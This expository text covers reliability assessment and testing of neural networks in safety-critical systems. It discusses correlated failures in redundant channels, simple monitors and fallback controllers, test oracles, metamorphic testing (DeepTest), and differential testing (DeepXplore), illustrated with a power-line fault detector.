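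Suppose that one fault in 100 is a broken conductor on dry ground. The relay misses all of these faults and the network misses a tenth of them. If neither misses any other fault, their miss rates are 1% and 0.1%. Both miss the same fault one time in 1,000, because the relay fails every time the network does. Multiplying the two rates would give one in 100,000, but that assumes the misses are independent. The relay catches none of the faults that the network misses, although a log of all its decisions would show it to be 99% reliable.

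Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller. Call the two devices channels A and B, and let θ be the chance that a channel fails on a given demand, which is high for hard demands and low for easy ones. Then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. In the example, it is 0.00099, or 99% of the joint failure rate. It can be negative if each channel tends to handle the demands that are hard for the other, which designers hope for when they choose two very different methods. But designers seldom know the covariance, and they would need it to claim a specific joint failure rate.

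Two identical copies of a network are the extreme case of shared failure, since both always fail on the same input. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in critical operations, reports similar operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults that every identical copy contains. The established defence is to build the redundant channels differently.

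### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1980s study by Knight and Leveson, tested how much it helps to build safeguards differently. It examined N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the majority output is used. Advocates of this method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

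Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had passed several million tests.

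The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in 1,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

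Programs from both universities shared failures, so a common teacher does not explain them. Some of the mistakes came from the difficulty of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

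The experiment is less damaging to the case for diversity than its reputation suggests. The published counts imply that, averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on about 13 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If one correct answer were enough, a pair would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than the average program. But multiplying the individual failure rates predicts only 0.36 joint failures in a million, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36. That factor is specific to this task and these programs, and does not carry over to a network and a relay.

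Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested one application with small programs, and that their result did not show N-version programming to be useless. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method was always expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with it again. The lower cost does not make the versions' failures any more independent.

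Butler and Finelli show that it is not feasible to establish by longer experiments that a particular pair of very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, there is still a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of testing. Testers could then wrongly conclude that the programs are independent. An experiment can refute independence when joint failures are common, as in Knight and Leveson's case, but it cannot confirm independence where joint failures have to be extremely rare. For hardware, Butler and Finelli find the assumption of independence reasonable if the parts have separate housings and power supplies. They see no comparable physical basis for assuming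 that programming errors are independent, since these come from human reasoning, and there is no such basis for two networks trained on similar data either.

### A second channel simple enough to be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance, but only for pairs in which channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, and channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, in which case it never fails. They call a channel like B "possibly perfect" and ask for the probability that it is imperfect.

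The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because B either contains a fault or does not, whatever the demand, so a hard demand does not make a fault more likely. In the ordinary case, A's failure is a sign that the demand is hard and that B is therefore more likely to fail too.

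An assessor does not know either probability exactly, and the doubts about them may be connected. For example, if A fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assume that the pair always fails if one of them is justified:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

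If C is 0.00001, A is 0.001 and B is 0.01, the total is about 0.00002. Making both channels much better helps very little, because C keeps the total at about 0.00001 even if A and B fall to 0.0001 each and their product to 0.00000001.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. The primary system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler system.

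This changes what counts as evidence for a seldom-used safeguard. The case for perfection rests on inspection, proof and exhaustive testing of the safeguard itself, so it doesn't require waiting for the controller to make 299 errors, and it still holds if the controller improves. Bertolino and Strigini consider a probability of perfection above 90% plausible for a program of a few lines that does little more than compare a sensor reading with a threshold, provided its developers have checked it thoroughly. A neural network does not qualify. In a follow-up paper, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

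The simple channel's weak point is the condition it checks. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did what its designers had specified. Because a threshold matches the real danger better on some demands than on others, they treat that match as a matter of reliability and not of perfection.

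The same goes for the backup relay. Its logic may compare the current with 1,200 amperes flawlessly, but it is known to miss a broken conductor that draws less. The probability that the relay is imperfect across all faults is therefore 1, and the company can claim no credit for it under the formula. The company can use the formula for ordinary short circuits, where the relay might be perfect, but must treat low-current faults separately.

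### A simple controller that takes over

When a learned system controls a process, a backup has to be able to take control, not just raise an alarm. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee that normally runs the system, a monitor that checks for danger, and a simple safe controller that takes over when necessary. The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to prevent harm.

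*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version that the aerospace company Collins built for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and this estimate guides the steering. Three conventional monitors calculate the same distance from GPS, standard image processing and motion sensors, and a selector picks the one with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then lets the aircraft continue, slows it down or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with a proof that both components are correct.

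The team tested the design by running it with badly trained networks, a form of fault injection suited to learned components. One network had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This test is more realistic than forcing the output to a fixed wrong value, but the errors of a deliberately bad network may differ from the rare errors of a good one. That difference matters less for this design than for most, because the monitors check the aircraft's position rather than the network's reasoning. They should detect any error that pushes the aircraft off course, whatever its cause, unless their own measurements are wrong. Cofer leaves open whether engineers can always make the monitor and the backup simpler to verify than the network.

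Google has used a related design in operating data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe neural networks that choose cooling settings every five minutes. A local control system checks each action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and conventional rules are available as a backup. After some months the system was saving around 30% of cooling energy. Gamble and Gao do not report a formal proof of the backup rules, or how often the failover has been triggered.

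An aircraft on the ground can stop, and a cooling system can return to its old rules. The power line can also be made safe, since opening the breaker ends the fault, but a needless trip cuts off a healthy line. If the company lets either the network or the relay open the breaker, the line is exposed to false trips from both. However, ordinary short circuits then no longer depend on the network alone, and much of the safety argument for them can rest on the relay's simple logic. The network has no backup for low-current faults. If these make up one fault in 100, the line has one every ten years, and it would take about 3,000 years to show from service alone that the network catches 99% of them.

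## Deciding which outputs are wrong

A simulator or a testing tool can produce thousands of new inputs for the company's network in a day, including the low-current faults for which the line has no backup. But an input is only useful as a test if the tester has a test oracle, a way to decide whether the output is right. This is easy for a simple program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, whose answers anyone can look up. Most real programs have what software engineers call the oracle problem, which is that nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

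Neural networks make the problem worse because engineers use them for tasks that nobody can write down as rules. A complete specification would give the right output for every input, so a company that had one could run it instead of the network. Pei and colleagues point out that a complete specification for driving would amount to recreating a human driver's logic. Testers therefore rely on partial oracles, which can judge some outputs but not all.

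### Labels, simulators and physical limits

The most direct oracle is a person who looks at the input and writes down the right answer. If an engineer needs five minutes per recorded fault, labelling the 2,995 demands of the zero-failure test takes about 250 hours. People also disagree. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) showed artificial images of house numbers to pairs of people, who agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the tool that made them. Human labels are probably least reliable for the faults that matter most here, since a low-current fault can look like an ordinary load.

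A simulator can label its data with little extra work, because the program that creates a fault also records where and when it begins. But the labels hold only for the simulated grid and the kinds of fault it includes. Somebody also has to decide how to label borderline cases, and those decisions change the network's score. For example, "no trip" may or may not be the right output for a 50-millisecond window that contains a fault only in its last two milliseconds.

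Testers can use physical limits to identify some wrong outputs without labels. For example, a chlorine dose above the legal maximum is wrong whatever the state of the water. An output within the limit may still be wrong. On the power line, both possible outputs are within any limit, so the rule has to refer to the measurements. One such rule is that the network must trip if the current is far higher than any load could draw. Conventional relays already apply this rule, so it covers only faults that the company did not need a neural network to detect. It cannot show whether the network's output is wrong on low-current faults.

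### Checking one output against another

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should or should not change when a tester changes the input in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing self-driving cars, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that

sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7) and sin(0.7 + 2π) = sin(0.7)

If a program breaks either rule, it contains an error, even though the tester cannot tell which of the two values is wrong. The simplest relation is that running the same input twice must give the same output. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) uses it as a sanity check on the experiment.

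Each test needs two runs, which is cheap, but somebody who knows the subject has to find the relations. Their blind spot is consistent error. A program that returns zero for every input satisfies both sine rules. (Differential testing, which compares several systems on the same input, has a similar blind spot for errors that all of them share.)

### How DeepTest judges a steering angle

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic relations to three neural networks that had placed well in a self-driving contest. Each network predicts a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest takes an existing road image, the seed input, and changes its brightness, contrast or position, blurs it, or adds artificial fog or rain. The network should predict the same steering angle for the changed image because the road is the same.

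A rule that the two angles must be identical would raise far too many alarms, because a car can safely steer slightly differently on the same road. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty with systems that locate objects, where a slight drift in the detected position breaks exact equality. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed some error:

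(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on the original images

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the network's angles and the human ones on the unaltered images. The rule therefore needs human labels, but one label works for every altered version of an image. The tester chooses λ.

Suppose the mean squared error is 4, with angles in degrees. Then λ = 1 allows an error of 2 degrees, λ = 4 allows 4 degrees and λ = 9 allows 6 degrees. Four invented images show what happens:

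| Altered image | Error | Dangerous? | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain, straight road | 3° | No | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| Fog, wide road | 5.5° | No | False alarm | False alarm | Passes |
| Dusk, narrow bend | 5° | Yes | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Fog, narrow bend | 9° | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

No value of λ classifies all four correctly, because the harmless error on the wide road is larger than the dangerous one on the bend. A better rule would account for the width of the road, but adding such details brings the rule back closer to a full specification.

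The number of errors reported depends heavily on λ. Testing the same networks with the simple alterations, at one setting of a second threshold, Tian and colleagues report 23,391 errors with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10. They mostly used λ = 5, which is quite lenient. They list a mean squared error of 0.06 for one network, Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Taken at face value, this means that an error of almost 14 degrees would still pass with λ = 5.

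With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which the researchers judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. This rate is low, but they call their check subjective, and the rate does not measure how many real errors the rule missed. The total also overstates the variety of the errors, because 4,112 of them came from a single network in artificial fog and may well be examples of one weakness.

Some alterations break the relation. If DeepTest rotates an image by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may change, so a different output is not necessarily an error. Tian and colleagues used the second threshold to exclude such cases, keeping a simple alteration only if the network's mean squared error stayed close to its value on the original images. They did not apply this filter to fog or rain. If slightly darker images made a network steer badly everywhere, the filter would wrongly exclude darkening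 from the tests.

Newer tools use generative models to alter the images or derive the relations. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses one to add snow or narrow the lane, and limits how far the steering may change. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and three experts judged whether the relations matched the rules.

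### Relations for the power line

The company can write relations that need no labels, and apply them to years of recordings that nobody has examined. Let N be the network's decision, trip or no trip, for a window with three currents i and three voltages v, one of each for the conductors a, b and c. One relation is

N(ia, ib, ic, va, vb, vc) = N(ib, ic, ia, vb, vc, va)

This renames the conductors in rotation. A short circuit is a fault whichever conductor it is on, so the decision should not change. The conductors are not hung perfectly symmetrically, however, so the decision may correctly change for a few borderline windows.

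If x stands for the whole window, another relation is

N(x) = N(−x)

Current and voltage alternate between positive and negative, completing 50 or 60 cycles a second. Reversing the sign of every measurement describes the same event half a cycle later. Faults can begin at either moment, so a network that trips for only one of them is wrong about one, perhaps because its training data contained few faults of that kind.

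A network that never trips satisfies both relations on every window, and so does one that ignores all faults on the far half of the line. The company can find such gaps by testing the oracle itself. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that testers use an oracle in every run but rarely test it, so its faults go unnoticed. The paper adapts mutation testing, a standard remedy in which engineers plant known errors and count how many the tests catch. Here, the planted errors would show that the company needs to test the network on a set of labelled faults as well as check the relations.

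Another relation requires the decision to stay the same if no measurement changes by more than 2%. This is wrong for a power line, although it looks just as reasonable and testers use similar rules for images, where slightly different lighting should not change the label from "cat" to "dog". Suppose a 110-kilovolt line carries 600 amperes, and a tree touches one conductor through a resistance of 10,000 ohms. The voltage between that conductor and the ground is about 63,500 volts, so the fault draws about 6 amperes, or 1% of the load. If the network correctly trips the line, a test based on this relation reports a failure. Worse, if the company retrains the network until it obeys the relation, the network will learn to ignore faults like this one.

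A safer version would allow only changes known to come from sensor noise, and only where that noise is much smaller than the weakest fault the network has to detect. A test program will run even if the relation it uses is false, so someone has to check the physics first. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes a formal screening step for this. It also adds verdicts such as "inconclusive" and "outside the relation's domain" to the usual pass and fail.

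### Generated inputs that are not fair tests

Even if the relation is true, the verdict is worthless when the altered input is no longer meaningful. Conventional programs can often reject such inputs, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will output an animal label even for a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unreal but still be recognisable as a dog.

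Even a valid image may no longer match its original label. Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge images that five tools had reported as making a network fail. Most were valid, but on average only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. For the tool Sinvad, the share was 9%. In one case the expected label was 5 but people saw a 1, so the tool would have recorded a correct answer of 1 as an error. A version of DeepXplore modified to test a single network did better. Of its house-number images on which both judges agreed, 77% were valid and 79% of those kept their digit, so about 61% were real errors.

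Better image generators have helped only in some cases. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), the classifier misread 95 house-number images from one generator. Human judges accepted 22 of these as valid, and only 4 still showed the original digit. The best result was for pictures of pizza, where 65 of 71 images were usable. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that its own tool preserved the label in 79% of images, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier tools. This comparison used 20 raters, who agreed only fairly well.

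Automatic filters can remove some bad images, but they also make mistakes. The two filters that Riccio and Tonella tested matched human judgements 78% of the time. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) found that people accepted between 44% and 100% of the images that had passed automatic screening. Pulling each image towards the average of what the generator had learned often raised this share. For handwritten digits, the number accepted rose from 11 to 20 out of 25, but the images also became more alike. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare failures, because rare inputs tend to be far from the average.

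Few people can judge by eye whether a window of currents and voltages is valid. If a tool changes the numbers one by one, it will probably produce windows that no real grid could. A safer method is to change the simulator's settings, such as the fault's location and resistance, and let it calculate the measurements. The window then obeys the simulated physics and comes with a label, but the search cannot find failures caused by anything the simulator leaves out.

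Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a single wrong output does not show that a learned system is defective, since some errors are always expected. He objects that metamorphic testing adds test cases without considering how often such inputs occur. The objection is fair if someone reads the share of failed tests as a failure rate. But on the company's line, one valid failure can reveal a whole kind of fault that the network always misses, and missing that kind of fault can be enough to make the target unattainable.

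### Correct once and correct every time

Testers can also compare close variants of an input whose right answers may differ, if they supply an answer for each variant. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this for language models, the networks behind chatbots, in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that need the same skill.

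Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions and no mistakes in all 16 answers. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

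(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, when four tries must all be correct. The score for the family is the product of its four questions' scores. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If errors were spread evenly and independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four tries at the same question, so it nearly always missed the same few questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from answers that varied between tries.

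The differences between variants matter for the line-protection network, but the variation between tries doesn't, because the network gives the same output whenever it receives the same window. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. A tester who had tried only those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

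Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these scores are not failure rates for everyday use. The project also shows how much work a good oracle takes. After people had confirmed that 251 of the original questions were easy enough, the team removed 115 of the families because of ambiguous wording, faulty variants, wrong reference answers or grading problems. A language model graded the answers, and a model from another company reviewed those marked wrong, flagging about 3% of them as possibly right. That review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

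The company could group its own tests in the same way. Three rotations of the conductors and two signs turn each labelled fault into six windows, and the network passes only if it trips on all six. The six windows still count as one demand in the zero-failure formula, but they are more likely to reveal a weakness than a single window.

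## DeepXplore: a tool that searches for disagreements between networks

Differential testing requires only a second system built for the same task, whereas a metamorphic relation requires someone who knows how the output should respond to a change in the input. The tester runs both systems on the same input and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Programmers have long tested C compilers this way. If two compilers turn the same source code into programs that print different results, and the language allows only one result, at least one compiler has a bug.

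Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017 with DeepXplore. The tool starts with an input on which the networks agree and alters it until they disagree. It was the first to guide its search by how much of the network the tests had exercised. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this approach and also dates its beginning to 2017. *RobOT* (2021), a paper on a later tool, calls DeepXplore the first testing work for deep neural networks. That is slightly generous, because researchers were already making adversarial images, which fool a network through changes too small for people to notice.

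### How the search works

DeepXplore needs at least two trained networks, full access to their weights, and a set of seed inputs, which need no labels. One search goes as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the networks put in the same class c, such as "car".
2. Pick one network at random. The search will push this network away from c while holding the others there.
3. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
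4. Compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction that serves all these aims together.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the input stays realistic, and move the input a small step in that direction.
6. If the picked network now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test and go to the next seed. If not, return to step 3.

The run ends when the saved tests have activated a chosen share of all neurons. The aims in step 4 form a single number, the joint objective, which the search tries to raise:

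objective = sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks − λ1 × F_j(x)[c] + λ2 × f_n(x)

Here x is the input, F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, j is the picked network, and f_n(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. A larger λ1 puts more weight on changing the answer of network j, and a larger λ2 puts more weight on activating new neurons. Each step follows the rule

new input = old input + s × gradient of the objective

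where s is the step size. The sign is plus, not minus as in training, because the search climbs.

To illustrate one step, suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks A and B both classify it as a car because each gives that class a probability above 0.5. The search has picked B as the network to push away from that classification, and a neuron n that counts as activated when its output is above 0.5. Let λ1 be 1 and λ2 be 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, and let s be 0.5. The other numbers are invented.

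| | At the seed | Slope for pixel 1 | Slope for pixel 2 | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability of "car" | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.84 |
| B's probability of "car" | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Activation of n | 0.10 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Joint objective | 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.42 |

The objective's slope for the first pixel is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.4, and for the second it is −0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.6. The step raises the first pixel by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.3, which gives 0.8 and 0.5. If the slopes stay the same over the step, B no longer classifies the image as a car, A's confidence is higher than before, and n is active. In a real network the slopes change during a step, so a search usually takes many steps.

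Now add a realism constraint. To imitate a change in lighting, DeepXplore may only make all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount, and the average slope decides which. Here the average is −0.1, so both pixels get darker. If they drop by 0.5 each, A's probability falls to 0.60 and B's to 0.35. The networks still disagree, but n stays at 0.10 because its two slopes cancel out. A constraint can thus put some neurons out of reach. (Another obstacle is that a ReLU neuron with a negative sum has a slope of zero, so the search gets no hint of how to activate it.)

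### Neuron coverage

Conventional software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. It is nearly useless for neural networks, since almost any input runs the same lines. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = number of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t / total number of neurons

In an example from Pei and colleagues' talk slides, one input activates four of seven neurons, for a coverage of 57%. If a second input activated two of those four and one new neuron, coverage would rise to five of seven, or 71%.

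The formula printed in the 2017 paper has "for all" inputs where it should have "at least one". Taken literally, it would give a score of two out of seven in this example, and adding tests could never raise that score. This is clearly a slip, because the paper's text counts a neuron as covered if a single input activates it. Later papers such as *RobOT* and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also define coverage that way.

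Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron coverage by running ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed 100% of the code in every network, but with a threshold of 0.75 they covered at most 34% of the neurons. In networks that recognise objects in photographs, they covered at most 1.5%. In another experiment, two images of the same handwritten digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared about 46.

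These results show that neuron coverage distinguishes between inputs where code coverage cannot, but not that a test set with high neuron coverage finds more errors. For the networks that detect malware in PDF files, the ordinary test set already covered 100% of the neurons, yet DeepXplore still found hundreds of disagreements. Researchers have since studied whether coverage predicts failures, using many other coverage measures.

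### Disagreements in 15 networks

The 15 networks covered five tasks, with three networks per task. For each network, Pei and colleagues used 2,000 randomly chosen inputs from the ordinary test data as seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary tests | Disagreements found from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 98.3% to 99.0% | 827 to 1,968 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 92.6% to 96.4% (right label among five guesses) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
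| Steering a car | Not comparable (the output is an angle) | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malware in PDF files | 96.2% to 96.5% | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malware in Android apps | 92.7% to 98.6% | 2,000 for each network |

On a laptop, with the best settings tried, DeepXplore found the first disagreement between the PDF networks in about 0.05 seconds and between the Android networks in 5.8 seconds.

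In the paper's opening example, a driving network correctly steers left on a bend. When the same picture is slightly darker, the network steers right, towards the guardrail.

The Android examples are even more convincing because the search could not change whether an app was malicious, and few tasks allow such a guarantee. The search could only add entries to an app's manifest, a file that declares, among other things, which permissions the app requests. It could not remove entries or change the code. A malicious app therefore stays malicious after the change, and a network that now classifies it as harmless is wrong whatever the other networks output.

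Pei and colleagues also used the tool to trace an error to its source. They trained one digit network on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". DeepXplore then produced images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By finding the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. This is useful for debugging, but it requires a network trained on clean data for comparison.

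### How much the coverage term adds

One could run the search without the neuron term by setting λ2 to zero. Pei and colleagues kept the term because they wanted varied tests, not many versions of one error. They compared the two settings in three runs on handwritten digits, each with 2,000 seeds:

| Run | Average "diversity", without and with the term | Neuron coverage, without and with | Disagreements, without and with |
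|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 and 283.3 | 69.4% and 70.6% | 871 and 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 and 253.2 | 66.7% and 67.8% | 789 and 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 and 182.7 | 68.9% and 70.2% | 734 and 658 |

Diversity rose by 7% to 30%, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. This trade may be less favorable than it looks, because DeepXplore measures diversity as the sum of all pixel differences between a generated image and its own seed. That sum measures how far the search moved each image, not how much the generated images differ from one another.

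This experiment allowed only brightness changes, which shift every pixel by the same amount, so a higher score means little more than a larger change in brightness. If the search had made every image very bright, the score would have been high even though all the tests probed the same weakness. The scores also vary a lot between runs, and run 1 without the neuron term scored higher than run 3 with it.

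DeepXplore also reached 100% neuron coverage on all five tasks, using between 6 and 35 seeds and taking from about 7 seconds for the digits to about three minutes for the Android apps. But for the digit, photograph and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left the fully connected layers out of the coverage measurement because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. Every neuron in these layers receives input from the whole previous layer. They are usually the last layers in such networks and combine the features found earlier into a decision. A neuron apparently counted as covered if its activation was above 0, the default threshold in the experiments.

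A few dozen inputs seem unlikely to test a photograph network thoroughly, so 100% coverage under these conditions is better seen as a low bar. With the same number of tests, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial ones. The gain is real but unsurprising, since only DeepXplore was designed to raise neuron coverage.

### Why the number of disagreements is not a failure rate

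DeepXplore turned 86% to 97% of the driving seeds into inputs on which the networks disagreed. The search keeps changing an input until the networks disagree or it gives up, so the percentage measures how often the search succeeds. The networks could still steer wrongly less than 1% of the time. Pei and colleagues chose the settings partly to make the search succeed often.

For the digit networks, the number of disagreements found had little to do with accuracy. The search found 1,968 for the middle-sized network, which classified 98.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 1,073 for the smallest, which classified 98.3% correctly.

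Suppose the grid company starts from 2,000 recorded faults, all of which its network detects, and a search produces 1,900 altered faults that the network misses. If all 1,900 are examples of one kind of fault that makes up one in 10,000 real faults, missing that kind adds 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand, a tenth of what the target allows. If the kind makes up one in 50, missing it adds 0.02, which is 20 times the target. The test results are the same in both cases because DeepXplore provides no information about the operational distribution.

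The 1,900 tests may also all have the same cause. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of disagreements alone is a poor measure of quality for image tasks, because tiny changes to an image that already causes a disagreement can produce many more.

Some disagreements may not reveal an error worth fixing. Pei and colleagues also compared a small digit-recognition network with near-copies of itself. The search took 616 steps on average to find a disagreement when the training sets differed by 100 of 60,000 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When they differed by a single image, it found no disagreement within its limit of 1,000 steps.

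Finding a disagreement between such similar networks is technically impressive, but it also suggests that the search can nearly always find a place where two networks' class boundaries differ slightly, and an input there may be ambiguous to people too. Engineers who combine networks in an ensemble expect occasional disagreement for this reason.

*DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a critique by Foretellix, which makes testing software for driverless vehicles, raises a similar problem. Sometimes a car could safely turn either left or right, or start a turn a little earlier or later. A disagreement between networks is therefore only a possible error, and someone has to check each one by hand.

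A wrong output may also be harmless. *Paper Summary* (2017), a blog post on DeepXplore, argues that a self-driving car can tolerate one misread image because it reads the images before and after correctly. Yinzhi Cao, one of the tool's developers, replied there that darkness lasts, so the car would misread the neighbouring images too, and that the search could change the steering gradually enough to get past a filter. This is plausible for lighting, but the 2017 experiments tested only networks, not complete cars.

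### When the majority is wrong

A disagreement shows that some network is wrong, if the input has only one right answer, but not which one. With three or more networks, Pei and colleagues suggest a majority vote. Suppose the company trains three networks for its line and runs them on a real fault, for which the right output is "trip":

| Networks that trip | Disagreement? | Majority answer | Result |
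|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Trip | No error to find |
| 2 | Yes | Trip | The vote identifies the wrong network |
| 1 | Yes | No trip | The vote blames the only correct network |
| 0 | No | No trip | Nobody notices the failure |

Differential testing does not detect a fault that all three networks miss. This case matters most to the company, and more seeds or a longer search will not help as long as the networks keep making the same mistake.

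Pei and colleagues list this as a limitation but consider it minor because developers usually build and train their networks independently. However, the three driving networks they tested were not very independent, since all were variants of one Nvidia design trained on the same recordings. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even programs written by separate teams shared far more failures than chance would predict, and training networks on the same data adds another source of shared failures.

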